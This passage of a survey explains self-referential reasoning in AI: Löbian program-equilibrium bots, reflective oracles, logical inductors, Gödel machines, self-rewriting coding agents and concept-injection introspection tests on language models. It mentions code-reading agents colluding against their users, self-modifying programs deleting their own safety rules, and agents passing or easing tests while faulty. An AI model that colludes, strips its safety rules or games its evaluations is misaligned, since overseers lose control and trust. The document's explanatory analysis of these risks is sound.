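A self-fulfilling proof can also be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs in Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, both get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason separately both defect.

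Programs that read each other's code can do better. The simplest one cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so a single extra space in one program would stop them from cooperating, as Caspar Oesterheld explains in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). A program called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") is less fragile. It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

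Two DupocBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. If there is a short enough proof that both cooperate, both programs find it and cooperate. The programs can prove this conditional from their code, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists, provided that the limit is high enough. An opponent can't exploit DupocBot by defecting, because a sound system never proves that a defector will cooperate.

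The same reasoning can also produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because a proof that both defect would cause them both to defect. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length, so these two mirror-image programs must make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

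Duclaux and colleagues have formalised these results in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, in about 159,000 lines written mostly by AI agents. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine such programs in Lean, and its automated system reproved 40 of the 45 theorems about what happens when they meet. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that AI agents that can read each other's code might use this kind of cooperation to collude against the people they work for.

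### Probabilistic reflection

Löb's theorem concerns proofs, and Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. Alfred Tarski proved a related limit in the 1930s: no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true". In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used probabilities to get around this limit. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls their result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

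The idea is a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences about P. It obeys a reflection principle. For any sentence φ and any fractions a and b:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".

So P assigns probability 1 to correct statements of its own probabilities to any finite number of decimal places, but not necessarily to statements of their exact values. This gap is enough to avoid the paradox. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.5". If P(G) were 0.4, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is less than 0.5. That statement is G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.6, P would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would have to be 0. The only consistent value is 0.5. P then assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 0.5 to P(G) being below 0.5.

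This gives an agent accurate knowledge of its own beliefs, but no usable way to compute them. Yudkowsky notes in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the proof shows that P should exist, but not how to compute it. No program can compute P, because P gives probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every sentence whose negation is provable, and no program that always finishes can separate the two kinds of sentence.

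P's ability to trust itself is also limited. The reflection principle describes P from the outside, and P might obey it without assigning high probability to the statement that it does. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that such a P can be certain that it is coherent, meaning that its probabilities respect the laws of logic and probability. But it can't assign any positive probability to being coherent and also obeying an internal version of the reflection principle. As with Löb's theorem, the difficulty arises when the system has to endorse the principle that makes it trustworthy.

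### Reflective oracles

A program can use the reflective oracle from the previous section to query behaviour instead of truth. It gives the oracle a number p and another program M, which may call the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and no if that probability is less than p. If the two are equal, it may answer at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in *Reflective Oracles* that such an oracle exists.

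*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that if a program queries a reflective oracle about whether it will probably return 1, then does the opposite of the answer, a valid oracle must answer yes or no with equal probability. A program can find its probability of returning 1 to any desired accuracy by querying whether it is above 0.5, then above 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and continuing to halve the range.

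Programs that share an oracle can therefore predict themselves and one another without an endless chain of simulations. Suppose two such programs play Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each could predict the other's choice with certainty, no pair of choices would be possible, because the loser would have switched. With a reflective oracle, each plays heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

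However, an agent's code may not determine what it will predict about itself. Suppose a program asks an oracle whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then returns 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle could always answer yes, always answer no, or give either answer with equal probability, and all three would be correct. The program can trust the answer, but the answer is correct partly because the program follows it.

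Fallenstein and colleagues also avoid the five-and-ten problem by assuming that the designer gives the agent a model of what would happen under each action. The agent then only has to compare the results. If the model gives $20 for one action and $15 for the other, the agent picks the first without proving anything about its own choice.

No program can fully replace a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes versions that are limit-computable, meaning a program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the right values, but there is no general way to tell when they have settled. An agent that has to act now would not know whether its current prediction of itself was final. These oracles are still a useful theoretical standard, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continues this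 work by combining them with an idealised method of prediction.

### Logical induction

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed the logical inductor, a method that a program can run. Each day, it sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of arithmetic, and the price serves as a probability. *Math for AI safety* compares the sentences to stocks, traded while a slow process reveals more and more theorems. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true. The one condition on the prices is that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

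For example, suppose the sentence is "the digit of π in this position is 7", for a position where nobody has calculated the digit. If no fast method can predict such digits, the prices of sentences like this should settle near 0.1. If they stayed at 0.3, a trader could profit in the long run by selling shares in many of them.

The same pressure makes the inductor learn its own prices with increasing accuracy, because traders could profit from any predictable error it made about them. The price of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5" tends towards 0.5. The inductor also comes to rely on its future prices, so if it learns that a sentence will later be priced above 0.9, it prices that sentence at roughly 0.9 or higher now.

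A logical inductor's trust in its proof system resembles people's trust in arithmetic, which has worked so far and which they expect to keep working. The inductor learns to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that no proof of up to a million symbols in the system reaches a contradiction, and later to the same claim for longer proofs. It never becomes certain that this holds for proofs of every length, because the system can neither prove nor disprove that.

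A program can compute a logical inductor's prices, unlike the probabilities of P or the answers of a reflective oracle. But the known algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and its guarantees are about the long run, with no useful limit on how long an error can last. A logical inductor also doesn't automatically solve the five-and-ten problem. A bet on what the agent would get by taking the $10 is cancelled if the agent takes the $5, so if the agent never takes the $10, traders can't profit by correcting a price that is too low. The agent would still need some form of random exploration.

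### When would an agent leave its own code alone?

An agent can trust itself without proving that its reasoning is sound if it expects no gain from changing how it reasons. Demski and colleagues study this possibility for updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have committed to before learning what situation it is in. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows UDT pays the $10, so it has no reason to rewrite itself before the toss.

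In one version of UDT, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a plan that involves self-modification, provided that its rewards depend only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any such plan, another plan produces the same behaviour without self-modification and is therefore just as good. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation and never has to rely on its later reasoning.

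Another version of the agent chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but means its choices may not be coordinated. Suppose the agent presses a red or green button twice, with no memory of its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red now, and it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. The agent will leave its code alone if we assume it never faces such situations, but Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

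The most important of the narrower assumptions is that the agent expects at least as much from "I will later do whatever is best" as from any particular later action it could name. A real agent can't always be sure what its later self will judge best, so *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the assumption to fail by a small amount ε and finds that the error carries through to the final result without growing. An agent with this much confidence in itself would not expect to gain more than ε by changing its code, but it might still make the change for a smaller gain.

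## What follows when a self-reading program can also rewrite itself?

A program that can read and replace its own text can make any change to it that a programmer could. But no general method can determine whether a change will be an improvement, or whether a safe program will remain safe after it. One response is to make no change without a proof. Another is to try a change and measure the result, as today's self-rewriting agents do. These agents have improved a good deal on benchmarks, although they rewrite only the scaffold, not the language model.

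### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program runs an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning program that controls a robot, alongside a proof searcher, which generates candidate rewrites and looks for proofs that they are worthwhile.

The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial software and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The axioms also define a utility function, such as the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. The software can include a full description of itself without infinite regress, for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

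Before it makes a rewrite, the machine must prove a statement of this form:

> Switching to the new program at time t gives higher utility than continuing with the present one.

This comparison is demanding because a machine that keeps its present program also keeps searching. Suppose a rewrite would gain 5 units of reward but end the search, while further searching would lead to a net gain of 8. The machine can't prove that switching now is better, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it is better than waiting for any alternative the machine might find later.

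The new program may overwrite everything except what the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the incoming data. It can replace the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher. It can replace the utility function too, but only if the machine has first proved that the replacement is better according to the current one. If repeating one simple action forever earned the most reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher to save time.

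Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false, in which case the guarantee may not hold. For example, if the axioms overstate how long a robot's battery lasts, the robot may validly prove that it should spend an hour on a rewrite, and then run out of power halfway through.

### Why the Gödel machine has stayed theoretical

One obstacle is how long the search for a proof can take. Schmidhuber's proof searcher runs every possible proof-writing program in turn and gives shorter ones more time. It needs at most a constant multiple of the time that the best of these programs would need alone, but the constant can be enormous. If the programs are written with 64 different instructions, a 20-instruction program gets about 1/10^36 of the search time. Schmidhuber suggested supplying useful theorems as extra axioms so that the machine would not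 have to prove them, but left open which ones.

A much better theorem prover would shorten the search, but there may be nothing suitable for it to prove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on the tasks and on how the underlying model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to derive the tool's effect from billions of weights and a formal description of future tasks. The Löbian obstacle makes this harder, because the machine has to rely on proofs that its later versions will find.

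Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove will help, and replies that humans could not do much about such improvements either. But people constantly adopt changes they can't prove will help, by trying them out.

### A program that prints its successor

A program can rewrite itself without proving anything. All it needs is its own text and a rule for changing it. This version of the quine has an extra slot, `%d`, which Python fills with a whole number:

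```python
n = 0
s = 'n = %d\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (n + 1, s))'
print(s % (n + 1, s))
```

The program prints its own text with `n = 1` on the first line. Running that output prints a version with `n = 2`, and so on forever.

Zhang and colleagues, whose July 2026 work on introspection the earlier sections discussed, propose a general model of such programs. Each generation does the following:

1. It reads its own source code from a description stored inside it.
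2. It simulates itself for at most T steps and records what happens.
3. An evaluator, V, judges the record.
4. A modifier, M, changes the source code in light of that judgement.
5. The program outputs the changed code, which runs as the next generation.

The source code consists of a body and a description of the body. The body contains a kernel that does the reading and simulating, settings that specify V, M and T, and a free area for data. Whenever M changes the body, it also regenerates the description so the two still match.

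As explained in the second section, the simulation in step 2 covers only the opening of the program's run, so the program can't simulate itself producing its successor. But the modifier can use the simulator to run a candidate successor on test problems before accepting it. This is probably more useful, since the candidate is a different program and can run to the end.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the Gödel machine is a special case of their model. If V accepts only a proof of Schmidhuber's statement and M searches for such proofs, the two designs make the same rewrites in the same order.

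### Which recursion theorem does the model need?

Zhang and colleagues derive their self-improving program from Rogers's form of the recursion theorem. That form gives a program that behaves the same as its own rewrite, which is not what the model requires.

The counting program shows the difference. Let f be the rule "raise the number on the first line by 1". The program with `n = 0` prints the version with `n = 1`. Its rewrite under f is the version with `n = 1`, which prints the version with `n = 2`. The two print different texts, so the counting program is not a fixed point of f. This program is one:

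```python
n = 0
print('hello')
```

The program prints "hello" whatever the value of `n`. If a self-improving program were a fixed point of its own rewriting rule, its successor would do exactly what it did, so the rewrite would not have improved anything.

Kleene's form of the recursion theorem repairs the derivation. Let Q(x, y) be the task "simulate program x for T steps, evaluate the record, modify x and output the result". Some program performs this task on its own text, so it outputs its own successor. Q can also use the input y, so that the program outputs its successor when y is the command "improve" and otherwise does its ordinary work on y. So the programs in the model do exist. The error does not affect the later theorems, because they rely on the stored description.

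Rogers's form of the recursion theorem also limits self-improvement. Every computable rewriting rule has a fixed point, a program whose behaviour the rule leaves unchanged, so no such rule improves every program. This hardly matters if there is a best program, since a rule could replace every program with that one. But if every program could be better, any rule will fail to improve some program that could have been improved.

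### Can a self-rewriting program become any other program?

Zhang and colleagues state a completeness theorem that some finite series of rewrites can turn any program of their kind into any source text. In the proof, a modifier works through the possible contents of the data area until the target text appears. Another modifier then outputs that text as the next program.

The program can replace even its own kernel while every intermediate version still works. The first rewrite stores the new kernel as data, the second redirects execution to it, and the third overwrites the old kernel, which is no longer in use.

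But Zhang and colleagues also define a rewrite so that each program has exactly one successor, produced by its own V and M, and therefore follows a single path. The counting program leads only to copies of itself with larger numbers, and adding a simulator and an evaluator would not change that. The theorem holds only if someone can freely choose V and M, and then it is almost obvious, because they could choose a modifier that ignores its input and prints the target text.

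This weakens a corollary that Zhang and colleagues draw about safety. They conclude that nothing inside the program can guarantee a rule in its source code, such as "never delete the user's files", because some series of rewrites removes the rule. An evaluator that rejects such rewrites does not help, since it is part of the program's text and can be rewritten too. They infer that a guarantee needs a boundary outside the program's reach, such as hardware or human control.

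A rule is not safe merely because it is in the source code, but a program that can rewrite itself will not necessarily remove it. If the template in the counting program included such a rule, the way the modifier works would ensure that every generation copied it unchanged, and we could prove this before running the first one. A Gödel machine, by contrast, would drop the rule if it proved that doing so increased its utility. Neither program is protected against hardware faults or outsiders who edit the code, so an external boundary may still be worthwhile.

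Another of their theorems applies Rice's theorem to improvement. If a program's score depends only on the function it computes, and some programs score above a given threshold while others don't, any evaluator that always gives a verdict on whether a successor clears it will sometimes be wrong. A proof about a particular change may still be possible. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging only what happens within T steps, so their verdicts can be completely reliable for those steps but wrong about everything the successor does later.

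### Is the introspection threshold proved?

Von Neumann believed that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. They claim that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if its first version has the architecture described above, with a usable description of itself. They call this the Introspection Threshold Conjecture and add that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance.

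The supporting theorem is narrower. It concerns a program that can make any chosen edit to its own text, leave the rest unchanged and still keep this ability afterwards, without receiving any of its text from outside. If such a program makes an empty edit, it must output its whole text. Since it can't store a full copy of itself, it must generate the text from a shorter description, as a quine does.

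This argument assumes that a program edits itself by writing out a complete new version. A program that can overwrite one location in its memory can do so without reading the rest. A program also doesn't need to be able to make every possible edit in order to improve. A chess program could keep improving its table of positions for years without being able to change the code that loads the table. Conversely, the counting program has a complete description of itself and never gets better at anything.

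Zhang and colleagues support the idea of a threshold by pointing out that current self-improvement methods soon stall. In Self-Refine, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains level off after a few rounds. The cause may be the model's poor description of itself, but it could also be poor judgement of its answers. Zhang and colleagues also note that even a system with a perfect model of itself would degrade if it were repeatedly trained on its own output.

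The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that can open its own files, because the file system supplies its text from outside. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but they place such an agent below the threshold because it depends on its surroundings. That dependence is a weakness, but a quine also depends on its surroundings, since it needs an interpreter. The theorem doesn't limit how far an agent can improve by reading its own files, so for the agents people actually build, the threshold is more a definition of autonomy than a barrier to improvement.

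### Will a safe program still be safe after its next change?

Gumbau Mezquita, in the June 2026 paper on unverifiability discussed earlier, considers a rule that turns every program into its next version, and a safety property that depends only on what a program computes. The central theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the change preserves its status, so that a safe program stays safe or an unsafe one stays unsafe. It has three conditions:

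- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and the rule leaves it unsafe.
- The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.
- If two programs compute the same function, so do their next versions.

Under these conditions, "keeps its status" is itself a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can answer the question even for programs already known to be safe, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule makes every program run forever on all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, and the answer for these programs is always no. The general question is undecidable here only because it includes programs whose current safety is unknown.

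For other rules, the stronger conclusion is true. Call a program safe if it outputs 0 on input 0, and suppose the rule shifts the inputs by one, so that the new version does with input 0 what the old one did with input 1. Take any program M and write another that outputs 0 on input 0, but on input 1 runs M first and then outputs 0. This program is safe before the change, and it stays safe if and only if M halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether a program stays safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

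Developers can avoid the problem by restricting how a program can change itself. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the theorem need not apply to a system that chooses from a small, fixed set of permitted transformations, though such a system gives up some possible improvements. For example, a change that only makes the code faster preserves every semantic property. Developers can also give every new version the output check that Melo and colleagues proposed, so that the version delivers only outputs the judge approves.

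The third condition also excludes many realistic cases. An agent edits its text, so two agents that behave identically may make different edits if their texts differ. The theorem does not cover such editing rules, although some of them are no doubt just as hard to predict.

Every generation of the counting program prints a different text, so the program's behaviour never stops changing, yet it is easy to prove that no generation will ever print the word "delete". Gumbau Mezquita's stronger claim, that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, is therefore not true in general.

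A developer can also stop the system after each change and check the new version before it runs. This may be slow, and if the new version starts before the check is finished, it acts unchecked until then.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

The first practical systems named after the Gödel machine test their changes instead of proving them beneficial. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) links the appearance of these systems to the arrival of powerful language-model agents, which can read and sensibly edit a codebase. The systems get their own code by opening files or inspecting a running program, so none of them needs a quine.

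*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Gödel Agent of 2025 rewrites itself by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program while it is running. Live-SWE-agent, also from 2025, changes its scaffold during a run, mainly by making new tools for itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent that has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive only if it runs and can still edit code.

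Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran this process for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real Python projects, the run took about two weeks, and the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had given itself finer editing tools and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

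The archive partly makes up for the lack of foresight. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a new version scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later outperformed every earlier agent. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded both versions.

| System | What it reads | What it changes | How changes are checked | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
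| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | Its own code | Its whole Python codebase | Benchmark score | 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own code and test logs | Its tools and workflow | Benchmarks, in stages | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | Its own code | Its own code | Benchmark scores of a version and its descendants | 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks |
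| Hyperagents (2026) | Its own code, earlier versions and their scores | Its code, including the part that makes changes | Benchmarks in several fields | 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot |

These results can't be used to rank the systems, because they come from different models and different sets of tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a more recent score of 78.3% on the 60-task set, which Liu and colleagues obtained in 2026 with a newer open model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues add that SWE-bench is probably in the training data of many models.

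Their own tests give a better idea of how much the scaffold contributes. They ran the original and evolved scaffolds with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model that had played no part in the evolution. The original scaffold solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With another model, o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23% to 33%.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a version by how well its descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's creators proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing this performance exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate it from the descendants it has already tested.

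### Can an agent get better at improving itself?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the same coding skill helps an agent solve tasks and edit itself. When a fixed copy of the original agent made all the changes instead, the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents were also better at making changes. But this link doesn't hold outside programming, since an agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't necessarily get better at editing its code.

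Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore let the agent rewrite the part of its code that decides what to change. They tested it on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. The paper review score rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewer agent that other researchers had designed, and the robot score rose from 0.06 to 0.372. When the part that decides what to change stayed fixed, the scores reached only 0 and 0.213.

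The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from learning to do so. The researchers also adapted a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine to each task by hand. It scored 0.59 and 0.348, and the differences from the hyperagents' scores were not statistically significant. The self-rewriting system may therefore have only matched human customisation.

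Stronger evidence comes from giving the evolved agents a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 attempts, the original agent typically produced no grader that scored above zero. Agents evolved on paper review and robotics produced much better graders, and a further test showed that nearly all of this benefit came from the part of the agent that makes changes. The agents had added a lasting memory and a record of past performance, which are useful for improving almost anything.

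Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the improvement accelerates or continues without limit. Their language models stayed frozen, whereas the model in Fan and colleagues' experiments edited its own weights. The agents also could not change the tests or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agent to modify next.

Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach prevents it from raising its score by making them easier. Among newer systems, AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in separate stages. But no finite set of tests can guarantee good behaviour on inputs it doesn't cover. Gumbau Mezquita describes a series of programs in which version t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and wrongly on every later one. If the tests for version t stop at input t, every version gets a perfect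 score despite being faulty.

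## Can language models report their own activations?

Some language models sometimes detect that a researcher has changed their activations, but they miss most changes and often misdescribe the ones they detect. In the best-known experiment, the strongest models detected and correctly named the change about one time in five. These models can't use a file or tool to look up the change, so any information about it must reach their reports through the network's own connections. Researchers disagree about whether the reports show introspection or only a reaction to something odd.

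### What a transformer can read of itself

Almost all language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer receives the current token's activations directly from the layer below. It also uses the activations of earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which combines the information it has learned to select from them. The software caches this information to avoid recomputing it for every new token.

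In a model with 64 layers, the activations of layer 30 at the first word of a prompt can therefore affect layers 31 to 64 at all later words, but they can't directly affect layer 20 at any word. No layer reads the activations of layer 64, which influence later steps only through the token the software samples. So a transformer can use many of its past activations, but it can't read the later layers of the same pass or, as the first section explained, its weights.

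Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a model a document that describes these routes and concludes that the architecture doesn't rule out introspection on earlier states. But using activations is different from reporting them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model has to use its activations to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and nobody calls that introspection. They compare introspection to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

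*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its training taught it to do so fails this condition, although it is right.
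- The dependence must be internal. A model that notices it keeps mentioning the sea, and infers that something has changed, is only reading its own output.
- The model must represent the fact about its state before it reports it. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model to output "love" and it writes "I am thinking about love". It may have begun the sentence in the usual way and then picked the likeliest word.

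Lindsey has only indirect evidence on the last condition and does not address whether models have experiences. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), some scholars link human introspection closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

### How concept injection works

Conversation alone can't show whether a report meets these conditions, because models train on human descriptions of introspection and can imitate them. Lindsey's method, concept injection, puts a known state into the model and checks whether the report changes. It has four steps:

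1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread", and record its activations at one layer just before it replies. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The result is a concept vector, a list of numbers that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. Then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
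3. On injection trials, multiply the concept vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have another language model grade the reply. To count as a success, the reply must be coherent, report a thought, name the right concept, and report the thought before mentioning the concept.

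For example, if three activations are 1, 0 and 2, and the matching numbers in the concept vector are 0.5, −1 and 0, an injection of strength 2 changes the activations to 2, −2 and 2.

The order of events in step 4 matters because an injection also makes the model more likely to talk about the concept. In one trial with a vector for amphitheatres, the model first denied detecting anything. It then wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer. The model could have inferred the injection from its own output.

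### What Anthropic's models detected

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. They were the most capable models in the experiment, which predates Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may perform differently. The ordinary versions of the Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, but some variants trained to minimise refusals gave many.

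A model with this record is much more informative when it reports a thought than when it denies one. Suppose researchers inject a thought in 50 of 100 trials, and the model reports a thought in 10 of those 50 and in none of the controls. All 10 reports are correct, but only 50 of the 90 denials are.

The model succeeded most often when the injection was made about two-thirds of the way up the network, at strengths of 2 or 4. It usually missed weaker injections, while stronger ones dominated its reply. After a strong injection of "dust", it described a speck of dust as if it could see one. After an injection of "ocean", it denied having any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then they led to reports in only 9 of 100 trials.

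The model also needed to be told what to look for. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection. It answered yes 42% of the time under injection, up from 20% without it, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

### Intended words and deliberate control

In another experiment, Lindsey didn't tell the model about injection. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, a technique called prefilling. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that, and it usually replied that the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the bread vector while the model was reading the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread.

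Injecting the concept of bread after the forced reply did not have this effect, and injecting the matching concept had more effect than injecting an unrelated one. This suggests that the model compares the word with its activations from before the reply, rather than inferring from the text alone what it would have said. The model's record of its intentions is therefore useful, but anyone who can edit those activations can easily falsify it. The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway up, and the best layer for the first experiment did not work here, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

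Models can also control their activations to some extent. Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched that word's vector. The match was closer than when models were told not to think about aquariums, but even with that instruction it was usually closer than for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as a direct instruction, while just mentioning aquariums in the prompt had less effect or none. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the last layer, so it hardly affected what the model wrote. Lindsey acknowledges that this kind of control may not require introspection.

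### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

The Claude models are closed to outsiders, so other researchers have repeated these experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and a stricter design. They injected a concept only while the model processed an opening exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance, and removed it before asking their question. The fixed text kept the injection from changing the model's earlier words, and removing the concept ended the disturbance, so the only remaining trace was in the cache.

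The researchers measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". With a plain question, an injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. After they added the document that explains how earlier activations reach later layers and summarizes Lindsey's paper, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

Although the figure for the plain question is low, the network can evidently carry information about an injection that doesn't appear in its answer. The researchers found this signal with the logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. The signal appeared at about layer 48 of 64. On injection trials, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60, but it fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

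It is less clear why some prompts bring this information out. The document may seem to have taught the model how to inspect itself, but three other results count against that:

- Telling the model, falsely, that the researchers had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth.
- The most accurate answers came from asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", after a passage of meaningless filler text. Accuracy, averaged over injection and control trials, was 84%, compared with about 70% for the true description and the document.
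- In a 70-billion-weight Llama model, the document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning tampering with a model's internals may trigger a trained habit of denying inner states, and that vaguer wording avoids this, but they haven't tested the explanation. The question about salience has a weakness, since a model could answer it correctly just because the injected concept is influencing what it writes.

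### Detection without identification

Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model named the right concept, but noticing an injection and naming it may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. Depending on the layer, the Qwen model reported a thought in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent replies but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. For the Llama model, the ranges were 4.3% to 31.7% and 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 and 50 control trials, so the true false-alarm rates could still be several per cent.

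Of the Qwen model's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The Qwen model gives "apple" a probability of 97% when the prompt is just "Name a word". If a model could partly read an injected concept, its mistakes should instead resemble the concept, such as "ship" for "ocean". Even excluding "apple", the Qwen model's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts.

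In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's acknowledgement, "Ok", with the concept word ("Bread") before asking about injected thoughts. On injection trials, this hint improved naming more than detection at every layer. The largest gains in the Qwen model were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for detection. On control trials the odd word caused no false alarms, so the models weren't simply reacting to strange text.

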